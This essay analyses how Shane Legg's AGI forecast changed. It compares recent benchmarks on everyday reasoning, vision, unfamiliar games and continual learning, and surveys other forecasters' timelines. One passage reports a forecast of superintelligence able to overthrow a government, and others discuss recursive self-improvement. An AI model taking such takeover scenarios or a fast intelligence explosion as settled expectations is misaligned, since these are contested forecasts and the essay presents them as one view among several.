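The result assumes that AGI has not already arrived, which Legg accepts but Jensen Huang and Greg Brockman dispute. It also assumes that both forecasts refer to the same event. Counting from the middle of 2011, or taking "by 2028" to include all of that year, still gives about 7%.

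The shape of the curve matters more. The log-normal curve from Legg's blog, with its mode in 2025 and its mean in 2028, is much narrower. Counted from the end of 2009, the mode is at 15 years and the mean at 18. For a log-normal curve, the square of the spread is two-thirds of ln(18/15), or about 0.12, so the spread is about 0.35 and the median is about 16.9 years, near the end of 2026. Repeating the earlier calculation with this curve gives about a 14% chance of arrival before 2028, which is twice the 7% but still far below 65%.

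### How far Legg changed his mind

The same method gives a figure for each date on which Legg repeated his forecast. The last column shows the year by which AGI would have a 50% chance of arriving, according to someone who relied only on the 2011 interview and the fact that AGI had not arrived by that date.

| When | Chance before 2028 on the 2011 curve | Legg's figure | Even odds on the 2011 curve |
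|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 50% | 50% | 2028 |
| October 2023 | 25% | 50% | 2033 |
| December 2025 | 13% | 50% | 2035 |
| November 2026 | 7% | 65% | 2036 |

In 2023 and 2025, Legg said "by 2028". If he meant by the end of 2028, the curve gives 30% and 19%, both still well below 50%.

If Legg had kept his 2011 forecast and adjusted it only for the passing of time, his even-odds date for AGI would now be around 2036. His actual even-odds date is before 2028, about nine years earlier. His casual remark in 2022 about "a decade" is close to the 2011 forecast, whose even-odds date had by then moved to 2032. If he meant the remark seriously, most of his change of mind came after it. But he said "maybe", and one loose phrase on a podcast isn't enough to establish when his beliefs changed.

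The size of the change also shows how strong his evidence would need to be. Moving from 7.4% to 50% requires evidence about 13 times as likely if AGI arrives before 2028 as if it does not, and moving to 65% requires a ratio of about 23. If he started from the narrower curve on his blog, the ratios would be about 6 and 11. These ratios are large but not absurd, given that in those fifteen years AI went from barely recognising objects in photographs to proving famous theorems.

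The most recent change, from 50% to 65%, was also larger than it looks. The ratio of 1.9 ignores the almost one year that passed between the Fry interview and the November replies. On the 2011 curve, if AGI was going to arrive in the roughly two years between the interview and 2028, there was about an even chance that it would have arrived by late November 2026. Since it hadn't, the odds of AGI before 2028 should have roughly halved. To end up at 65% anyway, Legg needed other evidence with a ratio of about 3.5, which is still modest.

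All of this assumes that Legg weighed the evidence each time rather than repeating a familiar number. People often repeat old forecasts, and "50% by 2028" is easy to remember. If he did the same, an observer can infer little from his December 2025 figure of 50% about what he had learned since 2011.

The interviews offer some evidence that Legg wasn't just repeating his date out of habit. In 2023 he kept to it because he thought researchers had found a scalable way to build models with some degree of understanding, he could see fairly clear ways to fix most of their remaining faults, and he saw no "big blockers". When Patel asked what would be the most likely cause if AGI had still not arrived by 2029, he said he didn't know. That could mean the path really was clear, or that he hadn't looked very hard for obstacles. The change to 65% is better evidence that he does revise his estimate, although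 he didn't explain the change.

### Whether the event became easier

Alternatively, Legg may have kept the date and made the prediction easier to meet. "Minimal AGI" sounds like a weaker claim than "human-level AGI", especially since he now treats full AGI as a separate, higher level. A forecaster whose deadline is approaching would naturally be tempted to do this, perhaps without noticing.

If the human-level AGI of 2011 was really full AGI, Legg's forecast for it has moved later. He puts full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, so it would reach even odds between about late 2030 and late 2033, though adding an interval to a median is only approximate. That is two to six years later than 2028, but still about three to six years earlier than the 2036 date from the old curve. The chance of full AGI before 2028 would be close to zero. On this reading too, he would have become more optimistic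 since 2011, but by much less than the unchanged date suggests.

Legg's comments from 2011 make this reading less likely. He told LessWrong that "human level" was "a rather vague term" and that such a machine would no doubt be superhuman at some things and subhuman at others. He also expected that the people who understood the machine would scale it up to something significantly superhuman before it began improving itself. A machine that matched the best human scientists could presumably have led that work from the start, so his human-level AGI seems closer to a typical person than to the best scientists.

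Legg's standard is stricter in one respect than it was in 2011. The machine he described then could be worse than people at some things and still count as human-level, but one such weakness could disqualify it under the test he proposed to Fry.

But he does seem to have dropped the requirement for physical skills. His proto-AGI of 2011 needed basic control of movement, and the brain-like design he admired in 2009 included precise motor control, so he probably expected a human-level AGI to be able to move about and handle things. Minimal AGI only has to do cognitive tasks, which makes it considerably easier to achieve if robots take much longer to develop than software. The change had happened by October 2023, when he defined AGI by "cognitive things", so it can't explain why his figure rose from 50% to 65% over the next three years.

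## How close current AI systems are to the bar

Legg told Hannah Fry in December 2025 that three weaknesses kept AI below his bar for minimal AGI: understanding images, continual learning (picking up new skills over time, as people do in a new job) and some kinds of reasoning. A year later, the best models reason about everyday situations roughly as well as ordinary people do. They still misread some simple pictures, though probably no more often than people do. There is much less evidence on continual learning, which is the weakness most likely to make them fail Legg's test.

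### Everyday reasoning

SimpleBench has more than 200 multiple-choice questions that require only high-school knowledge. Some are about how objects move and change over time or how people behave, and others are trick questions with misleading wording. Nine people averaged 83.7%. The team originally said that ordinary people beat every AI on the test, including the leading model at the time, Claude Fable, which scored 81.9%. The team has since crossed out that claim on its website, presumably because a newer model beat the human average.

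It seems fair to call the result a tie despite Claude Fable's 1.8-point deficit. The standard error of a score near 82% on 200 questions is about 2.7 points, and nine people are a very small sample.

The same generation of models is far better than a typical person at formal reasoning. VentureBeat describes a project in which the physicist Nathaniel Craig supplied a strategy for defining the Standard Model, the main theory of particle physics, on a grid of points. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then led the detailed work on the proof.

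### Humanity's First Exam

Most benchmarks measure the hardest problems an AI can solve, so they show little about whether it gets easy ones right. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) is an attempt to fill this gap. All nine authors work at Google, most at Google DeepMind, and one, Ryan Burnell, also worked on the ten-faculty method for measuring AGI.

They used AI mistakes that people had shared widely on social media to list 23 narrow skills, such as counting objects, naming colours and doing simple sums, and then wrote new questions for each skill. They kept a question only if it was easy to explain, could be solved with common sense or by looking, and would make a leading AI's failure seem absurd. At least one of five models available in May and June 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, also had to get it wrong at least once in four tries.

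One question shows some coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word.

Humanity's First Exam has 544 questions in 136 families of four, each made up of an original question and three close variations. According to Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, 79 families use images and 57 use only text. Google published 112 of the questions and kept the other 432 private, so that developers could not train their models on the answers.

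Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. On a single try, the best five answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. The researchers also used a stricter measure, which gives credit for a family of four questions only if the model answers them all correctly on each of four tries. On that measure, the same five averaged 85.8%.

The strict measure separates the leading models much more clearly. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 92.4%, compared with 97.8% on a single try. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest of the 18 models scored 18.6%.

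The best five models all scored 100% on a lenient measure that requires a model to succeed only once in four tries. The exam therefore seems to contain no kind of question that these models can't do at all, though they sometimes fail at things they can do.

Visual perception errors accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. In Rojas's breakdown, 31% of all wrong answers came from misjudging a position, direction or path in an image, and 23% from miscounting objects. Legg's examples from a year earlier, counting lines and comparing cars, were of much the same kind.

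Image questions make up 58% of the exam, and the models were roughly twice as likely to get one wrong as a text question. More time to reason helped much less with images than with text. A plausible explanation is that a model that misreads an image bases the rest of its reasoning on that mistake.

The exam probably exaggerates how often models fail in ordinary use, because its authors chose questions that some model had already got wrong. *HumanSightBench* (2026), another vision test from the same month, covers seven areas, including tracking objects and reading text in images. Its creators had ordinary people attempt every question, and revised or removed those that took people too long or drew inconsistent answers. But they also filtered the questions to keep the test challenging for current models, which creates a similar bias. Tests built this way give poor estimates of an average failure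 rate, but they are better evidence that someone who searches hard can still find simple pictures that the models misread, and Legg's test includes such a search.

### How people do on the same questions

Legg's bar is a typical person, so a model's 97.8% is hard to interpret without a human score, which Faisal reports. Four people attempted each original question, and Google kept only the questions that at least three of them got right. These people averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, so the best models made fewer mistakes than they did, even though Google had picked the questions partly because people find them easy.

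Faisal reports only single attempts for people, so there is no human score on the strict measure. The raters could not have averaged more than their single-attempt score of 90.8%, because getting all 16 answers in a family right requires getting the original question right. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 92.4% on the strict measure. With only 136 families, that difference is well within the margin of error, but the raters' strict score would almost certainly have been lower than 90.8%. The best model is therefore probably at least as consistent as a person on this exam.

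People and models seem to make different kinds of mistakes. If at most one of the four raters missed any given question, the average human error rate of 9.2% means that one rater was wrong on about 37% of the questions. Human errors were thinly spread, as they would be if people were occasionally careless. Astra's errors must have fallen mostly in about ten families, where it got up to 29% of the answers wrong. If they had been spread evenly over all the questions, its 2.2% error rate would have produced a strict score of about 70%, far below the 92.4% it achieved.

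In Legg's test, a team searching for failures could do little with a one-off error, because the AI would probably get the question right the next time. But if errors cluster around one kind of question, the team could write more questions of that kind until it found one that the AI nearly always failed.

### Why consistency matters

A typical person's abilities are useful partly because they are dependable. Someone who can read a street sign today can read it again tomorrow, and an employer would hesitate to hire a person who could read signs only on some days.

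Small error rates also add up over a long job. If an AI gets each step right 96% of the time and never corrects itself, its chance of finishing without an error falls below half after 17 steps. At 98%, that takes 35 steps. Rojas uses the same reasoning to argue that a model with a high score on single questions could still fail most tasks with many steps.

The arithmetic is right, but the same argument would imply that people rarely complete long jobs. Someone who got each step right 90.8% of the time would finish 20 steps without an error only about 15% of the time, yet people complete jobs with hundreds of steps because they notice and fix most of their mistakes. For long jobs, an AI's ability to catch its own errors may therefore matter more than how many it makes. Humanity's First Exam doesn't measure that ability, because every question ends with a single answer.

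### Learning an unfamiliar game

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a test that comes closer to measuring learning. The organisation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark consists of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and then reach it. People can solve all the games.

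The score depends on efficiency as well as success. Before the launch, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, without selecting them for skill at puzzles. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by those who completed it. An AI that solves a level by trying everything will need many more actions than that.

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to the game and determines what the model has available from one move to the next. In the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The other harness used OpenAI's own features to keep Astra's private reasoning between requests and compress the history when it grew too long. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the one that kept its reasoning.

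ARC Prize repeated the test at six levels of reasoning effort, which control how much the model thinks before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Notes only | Reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra, run at maximum effort with its reasoning kept, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels and about half as many on average. The baseline is demanding because it leaves out people who gave up on a level. Astra is better than a typical person at working out the rules of a small unfamiliar world.

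Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose very quickly. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, a repost of an earlier ARC Prize announcement, gives the best score soon after the benchmark's 2026 launch as 1.5%. One reader commented that scores below 10% were effectively zero. Within months, Astra reached 62.7%.

### What the gap shows about memory

The model was the same in both set-ups, so the gap must come from what it could remember. In the right-hand column of the table, effort made little difference. Astra scored 96.7% even without reasoning before it acted, so the games were well within its ability. In the middle column, it had to condense what it had worked out into notes and rely on them at the next move, and it scored about 36 points lower even at maximum effort.

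Astra invented a compact shorthand for its notes to record where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make next. ARC Prize found these notes more precise and denser than those of other models. But a player can write down only what it already knows to be important, so it can easily leave out a tentative guess about why a door opened, which may turn out to be needed to solve the level.

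With notes only, Astra did better with no reasoning (35.2%) than with a little (17.5%), an odd result in the table that fits this explanation. A model that reasons briefly in private may lose its insights because it doesn't write them in its notes, while a model that can't reason in private has to write everything there. This is a guess, since ARC Prize does not explain the result.

The two sides of the argument about AGI cite different scores. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 99.9%. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) emphasises the difference between the set-ups. ARC Prize reports scores for both set-ups and believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with notes alone.

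The higher number seems more relevant to Legg's bar. The people in ARC Prize's study could remember what they were thinking a minute earlier, and a person who forgot everything but a few notes after each move would do badly too. The set-up also gave Astra no hints about the games, and any company would include something like it in a finished product. Legg's definition doesn't require a model to match people without ordinary software around it.

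### Learning after deployment

ARC Prize's participants attempted about nine games in each 90-minute session, or roughly one every ten minutes. Games that short can't measure continual learning, which takes place over months. Burnell and colleagues listed learning among the faculties with the largest gaps in existing benchmarks, and the newest results do little to fill that gap.

Neither set-up changed Astra's parameters, the numbers that store what it learned when OpenAI trained it. Everything it learned about a game was in its notes or its saved reasoning. A deployed system of this kind also has to keep everything it learns on the job in notes or saved reasoning.

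Written notes may be enough for some kinds of learning. An AI that misfiles an invoice can save a one-line rule and read it before filing the next one. An AI that can write code can also store what it learns as working software, a form of memory that people lack. In one experiment, ARC Prize gave Astra a place to run code, and it wrote its own tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find a path, then added one for combat and one to predict the guards' patrols.

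Other kinds of knowledge are harder to write down. An experienced receptionist can often tell which visitor is about to cause trouble, but couldn't explain how in a set of rules for a new colleague. If Astra lost a third of its score by relying on notes in games that take people ten minutes, it could lose a good deal more by relying on notes about six months in an office. OpenAI's compression did much better than the notes, but the sessions were still short compared with a job.

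### Frozen skills

The November 2025 essay *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, first published as "Frozen skills aren't general intelligence", makes the strongest version of this objection. It defines general intelligence as the ability to learn quickly from little data, and argues that a large stock of slowly acquired skills does not meet that definition. It puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 below 1 in 1,000.

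The essay's main example is AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that reached the top league of the video game StarCraft II. AlphaStar first imitated human games and then played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. The essay generously assumes that a professional player has practised for 16 hours a day from birth to the age of 35, or about 23 years in total. On those figures, the human learned more than 2,500 times faster.

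AlphaStar also stopped learning once its training was over, while its opponents kept learning. According to the essay, some top players conjectured that AlphaStar's results levelled off because the few people at its level played it repeatedly and worked out how to beat it. The machine would have the advantage in a match of five games in one sitting, but the person would have it over a hundred games in a month. Most jobs are more like the hundred games, because customers, rules and colleagues keep changing.

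The essay then argues that more computing power can't close the gap. It cites a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord that repeating the increase companies have already made in reinforcement learning, one kind of training, would take five times the electricity the world generates in a year. It adds that many skills leave almost no data to train on. Psychotherapists, for example, rarely record their sessions.

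Some of the essay's claims are now out of date. It asked why no language model had produced a correct and novel idea in any scientific or technical field, but a year later AI had helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. The claim that AI learns slowly also needs narrowing. Training is still slow and takes enormous amounts of data, but ARC-AGI-3 shows that a trained model can learn the rules of a new game from fewer actions than a person needs. The essay's author did not expect slow training to produce a model that learns quickly, at least not soon.

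The essay's objection about freezing is harder to answer. Astra learns quickly within a session, but the model doesn't retain what it learned afterward. The disagreement is now about whether saved notes, saved reasoning and tools it builds itself can replace a memory that keeps changing. If they can, the objection largely disappears, and companies may need only better engineering to pass this part of Legg's test. If they can't, someone has to find a way for a model to keep learning after deployment without losing what it already knows, and nobody knows when that will happen. Legg's 65% makes most sense if he expects the engineering to work or thinks the research is well advanced.

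### Long tasks

Models can now do demanding work that lasts for hours, but often not consistently. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) gave seven models about 100 programming tasks in codebases they had not seen before, and ran each model five times on each task. Of 699 model-task pairs, only 26 earned full credit on all five runs, and only 14 scored zero on all five. In nearly all the others, the model did part of the work, or did all of it on only some runs.

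The two leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, also had different strengths. Their scores differed by 40 points or more on 14 tasks, with Claude ahead on eight and Astra on six. People who use only one of them would get a rather different idea of what AI can do, depending on which one they use.

Scientific work shows the same pattern. *Benchmarking LLM abilities on postdoc-level natural science problems* (2026) compared the average of three runs with the best of the three. On the particle-physics tasks, six of the eight models scored between 0.63 and 0.71 out of 1 on their best runs and differed mainly in how often a run failed.

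Neither result counts directly against minimal AGI, because a typical person would score close to zero on both tests. The results matter more for "Levels of AGI", which sets a stricter bar by comparing an AI with the median skilled adult. They also suggest that current models are generally unreliable, well beyond their trouble with pictures.

Ordinary office work would be a fairer test, but the published scores are hard to interpret. According to the AGI Society, OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, in which an AI operates a computer, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Nobody can tell whether 41.4% is above or below the bar without knowing how typical people would do on the same tasks. The College Fix's *‘Far from human level’* (2026) reported in July that models scored below 25% when researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, tested them on job tasks from more than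 50 industries. That was before OpenAI released Astra, and one person would also do badly on tasks from that many industries.

### Claims that AGI has already arrived

Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang based their September 2026 claims on Astra. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that at the launch on 3 September, Brockman called Astra a "generational leap" but left users to decide whether the model itself was AGI.

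Huang was less careful three days later. The Next Web (2026) points out that he was replying to Chase Lochmiller, whose company built the Texas data centre for OpenAI and who had called Abilene "the birthplace of AGI". In the same post, Huang mentioned that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and that 400,000 more were on the way. His post is weak evidence that AGI exists because he was congratulating a customer.

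Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*, reports that Huang had already claimed in March that AGI had been achieved, when recent research papers had reached the opposite conclusion. Soon afterwards, the best model in the world scored 1.5% on games that ordinary people can solve. Huang must mean something by AGI that is much easier to reach than Legg's minimal AGI.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI companies, answered within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, from the consultancy Forrester, supports Huang's conclusion but agrees that his post sounded like marketing. Forrester complains that critics keep moving the bar for AGI towards superintelligence, and says that several of the ten achievements Marcus asks for would need something closer to superintelligence.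 This may be a fair criticism of Marcus, but it doesn't apply to Legg, who has described his bar in nearly the same words since 2023.

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told the Australian technology magazine Information Age he was confident that people could find simple tasks that defeat Astra but not a child of eight. That is close to the second half of Legg's test. Humanity's First Exam came out less than three months later, and even Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, sometimes failed its easy questions. Walsh was probably right, although an eight-year-old would also fail some of those questions.

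The AGI Society made the most systematic comparison. It listed tests proposed since Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, and looked for Astra's results on each. It started from the view that no test for AGI is generally accepted. For some tests, including Turing's, it found only evidence from earlier GPT models. Others require a body, such as the coffee test attributed to Steve Wozniak, in which a robot has to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. These are irrelevant to Legg's bar, which covers only cognitive tasks.

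The AGI Society also warned against adding up the achievements of different systems. Days after the launch, OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, but a more capable internal model had found the proof and Astra had only formalised and checked it. The same caution applies to Legg's forecast. If different models are best at pictures, programming and mathematics, no single AI has yet matched a typical person at everything, unless somebody combines them into one system that does.

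ARC Prize, whose result both sides cite, declined to call Astra AGI. It regards the model as a major advance, but points out that ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most situations people face.

### The gaps under Legg's definition

The best public models of November 2026 could probably complete most of a fixed set of short tasks as well as a typical person. They match or beat people on the everyday questions in SimpleBench and Humanity's First Exam, and they learn new games faster than people do. If Legg's test consisted only of such tasks and allowed the AI as many mistakes as people make, Huang and Brockman would have a reasonable case.

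Current AI systems would be less likely to get through the search for failures. Google is already running a similar search. Rojas reports that until 15 December 2026, anyone can submit everyday questions that current models get wrong, for a share of $50,000 in merchandise. Legg's team would have more time, could look inside the model, and would know from published results to start with positions and counting in pictures. It would very likely find simple images that the AI misreads nearly every time. But this gap is narrow and well measured. Developers know where it is, and they seem more likely than not to close it by the end of 2027.

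Continual learning is a more serious obstacle. A typical person goes on improving at a new job for months. To test an AI on this, the team would only have to give it unfamiliar work for a few weeks, correct it as a manager would, and compare it with people doing the same work. Current systems would probably do worse than the people, though nobody seems to have published such a comparison. ARC-AGI-3 scores showed how quickly AI was catching up with people, but no similar series of scores exists for learning on the job, so outsiders have no trend from which to judge whether AI can catch up in 13 months.

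## How other forecasts compare and how past ones have fared

Legg's 65% chance of minimal AGI before 2028 falls between other forecasts from 2026. In November, several forecasters expected AI that beats the best human experts almost as soon as Legg expected AI that matches a typical person. A panel of experts asked in the spring expected AGI around 2050. Much of this gap comes from different definitions of AGI, and the rest comes from disagreement about how fast AI is improving. Since 2022, most forecasters have underestimated how fast it would improve.

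### Legg's colleagues

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, brought his forecast forward during 2026. Axios' *DeepMind CEO* reports that in May he still expected AGI around 2030 but now thought 2029 was possible. He was increasingly confident that the industry had found the right technical path and could see AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, becoming useful. By October he expected AGI in two to three years, or roughly 2028 to 2029. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, quotes him as saying, "I'm updating nearer and nearer."

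Hassabis seems to be more optimistic than Legg, though he sounds more cautious because he is forecasting something harder. He means an AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and he has proposed an "Einstein test" for it. Developers would train an AI only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could work out general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. His definition is close to Legg's full AGI, which would arrive between 2030 and 2033 on the interval Legg gave Fry. Hassabis expects it one to five years sooner than that.

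Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is closer to a sceptic. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a discussion published two days after Legg's replies, he gave a 10–20% chance of a "software-only singularity" within three years. In this feedback loop, AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI, which speeds up the research again. Years of progress would then happen in months, without more computing power or much new data from outside. Erdil's median year for full automation is 2040.

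Erdil also expects that by 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game sold on Steam and control robots well enough to fold laundry at about human speed. An AI that could learn any of those games would have made a lot of progress towards Legg's bar for minimal AGI. So Erdil could give minimal AGI a good chance of arriving before 2028 and still think full automation was more than a decade away.

### Forecasts of an intelligence explosion

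Erdil was talking to Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who gives more than a 50% chance that the same feedback loop will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo thinks companies are slightly more likely than not to automate AI research fully in 2027. He expects AI's remaining weaknesses, such as its need for enormous amounts of data, to disappear fairly quickly after that.

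Kokotajlo's group explained its reasons on 10 November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast two milestones. A company has a "superhuman AI researcher" if it would rather rely on AI with no human researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. They all think this will probably happen in 2027. "Top-expert-dominating AI" is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work. They give it a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development much, a condition Legg didn't attach to his.

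Lifland and colleagues relied mainly on METR's report on Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November. They then extended several recent trends, including the share of research tasks that Anthropic had automated. Most of these simple projections put the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher between July 2027 and the middle of 2028.

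Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind for a similar reason, but he put more weight on mathematics. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he writes that earlier in the year he would probably have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. AI has become very good at mathematical problems whose answers a computer can check. Patel argues that AI research is full of problems that can be checked in this way, because a researcher can measure whether a change makes training more efficient without knowing why it works. An AI that keeps trying combinations of known ideas could therefore make a lot of progress even if it never had a deep new one.

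Paul Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board, sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

### Prediction platforms and surveys

About 1,800 people on Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, have forecast when someone will announce the first "weakly general" AI. In the second half of 2026, their combined forecast had a median of 3 September 2027, with a 25% chance of an announcement after 1 November 2029. If the probability rises evenly between those dates, the chance of an announcement before 2028 is about 54%, not far below Legg's figure.

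A second Metaculus question is about "general" AI. According to Longterm Wiki, it requires one system to pass a Turing test, have robotic capabilities and do well on benchmarks of knowledge and programming. The median forecast was 8 November 2030, with a little under a 25% chance before 2028. Neither question closely matches Legg's standard for minimal AGI, which leaves out robotics but requires a much wider range of cognitive tasks than any short list of tests covers.

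Experts gave much later dates in a survey from April and May. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as a person. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming the panel does agree by then, the experts' median year was 2050. Superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events, also gave an 80% chance, but their median year was 2047.

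The 2050 date therefore applies only if the panel eventually agrees that AGI has arrived. Multiplying the two figures gives a roughly 40% chance that it does so by 2050. The experts put a quarter of the conditional probability before 2039, which gives about a 20% chance by then.

| Who | When | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg | November | AI that can do the cognitive tasks a typical person can do | 65% before 2028 |
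| Hassabis | October | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 |
| Patel | November | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Kokotajlo | November | Intelligence explosion leading to AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil | November | The same | 10–20% within three years |
| Erdil | November | Full automation | Median 2040 |
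| Lifland and colleagues | November | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Christiano | November | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | One in three within a year |
| Metaculus | Second half of 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | Median September 2027 |
| Metaculus | Second half of 2026 | "General" AI, including robotics | Median November 2030 |
| Expert panel | April–May | Affordable AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals | 80% before 2100, and if so, median 2050 |

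### Definitions and the pace of progress

An AI that beats top experts at virtually every task can almost certainly do what a typical person can, though one odd failure would be enough to fail Legg's test. Forecasters should therefore think minimal AGI at least as likely as this stronger AI by any given date. Lifland and colleagues give the stronger AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. They should give minimal AGI at least that much and probably more, so Legg's 65% isn't extreme by their standards.

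Erdil's low probability of an intelligence explosion doesn't imply that minimal AGI is unlikely, because AI could reach the level of a typical person and then improve only slowly. He and Legg may therefore disagree little about what happens before 2028.

Erdil and Kokotajlo gave very different probabilities for the same event, so they disagree about the pace of progress. They differ on how much further progress automated AI researchers could make with a fixed supply of chips and data.

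The gap between the expert panel's forecast and the AI Futures Project's must also come mostly from different views of how fast AI will progress. The panel's AGI has to beat 90th-percentile professionals at 90% of tasks, which is easier than beating top experts at virtually all of them. Yet the experts gave it only about a 20% chance by 2039. The panel's conditions on price and availability might add a few years, but hardly more than a decade. The gap may have narrowed since the experts answered, because they did so before METR's report and the autumn's mathematical results.

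Some forecasts are too vague to compare. The latest *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, makes nine predictions for the next 12 months, the last of which is simply "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 prediction be graded?"), points out that this prediction comes without a definition. Benaich grades his predictions every year, and of the previous ten he marked two correct, five partly correct and three wrong, but it is hard to see how he could grade this one without a definition.

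### The case for a longer wait

Karthik Tadepalli, who had largely endorsed METR's findings before he had second thoughts, argues in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) that METR's report is evidence about the automation of AI research, not about what happens afterwards. People who expect a long wait usually think that AI will get stuck on something outside the laboratory, such as collecting data about other kinds of work. The report doesn't address that question, so it shouldn't change their minds. This is probably the sceptics' strongest current argument, because it holds even if every number in METR's report is right.

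Tadepalli also doubts some of the numbers, because Anthropic's researchers probably had more computing power for experiments as well as better AI. If that computing power grew at twice its usual rate, a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt implies that progress would be about 1.24 times as fast as usual without any extra help from AI.

The researchers' own estimates of how much AI helps them also seem too high. In informal Slack polls in October, they reported that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. Tadepalli calculated that even a sevenfold speed-up would imply that Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their colleagues to keep the latest AI instead of going back to GPT-5.2. By the same reasoning, that implies a speed-up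 of about 1.3 times. The true figure is probably higher, because the question compared the latest AI with an older model rather than with no AI.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel concedes to sceptics that AI is still worse than people at almost everything, and says GPT-6 can solve famous mathematical problems but can't be his video editor. But he argues that advances in AI research tend to be general. For example, researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve translation, and it turned out to work for images and much else. Patel also helped fund a study of training data from 2019 to 2026, which found that better data explained more of the progress than better model designs did. Most of the improvement in the data, however, came from filtering it and generating artificial examples, and AI researchers can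 do both without expertise in other fields.

This is a good answer to the claim that AI research can't produce general improvements. It is less convincing for continual learning, the most serious remaining obstacle to minimal AGI. Automated researchers can test a new way of training a model many times a day, but they can't find out in a day whether an AI improves over six months in an office. They would have to rely on shorter tests, whose results might not carry over.

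Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI research, expects automation to help with some problems much more than others. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026), he predicts that AI will within a few years be superhuman at the engineering needed to run large numbers of chips. He thinks this will make experiments far easier without making models "dramatically different in nature". Lambert and Legg could both be right if continual learning needs only better engineering around existing models. If it needs a different kind of model, Lambert's view is a reason to put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 well below 65%.

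### How recent forecasts have fared

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes a newsletter about AGI, compares forecasts from roughly the previous 18 months with what had happened by October 2026. The forecasts came from superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders, the public and Todd himself. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, that AI researchers did better but still underestimated it, and that company leaders were mostly too optimistic, though only slightly.

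| What they forecast | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
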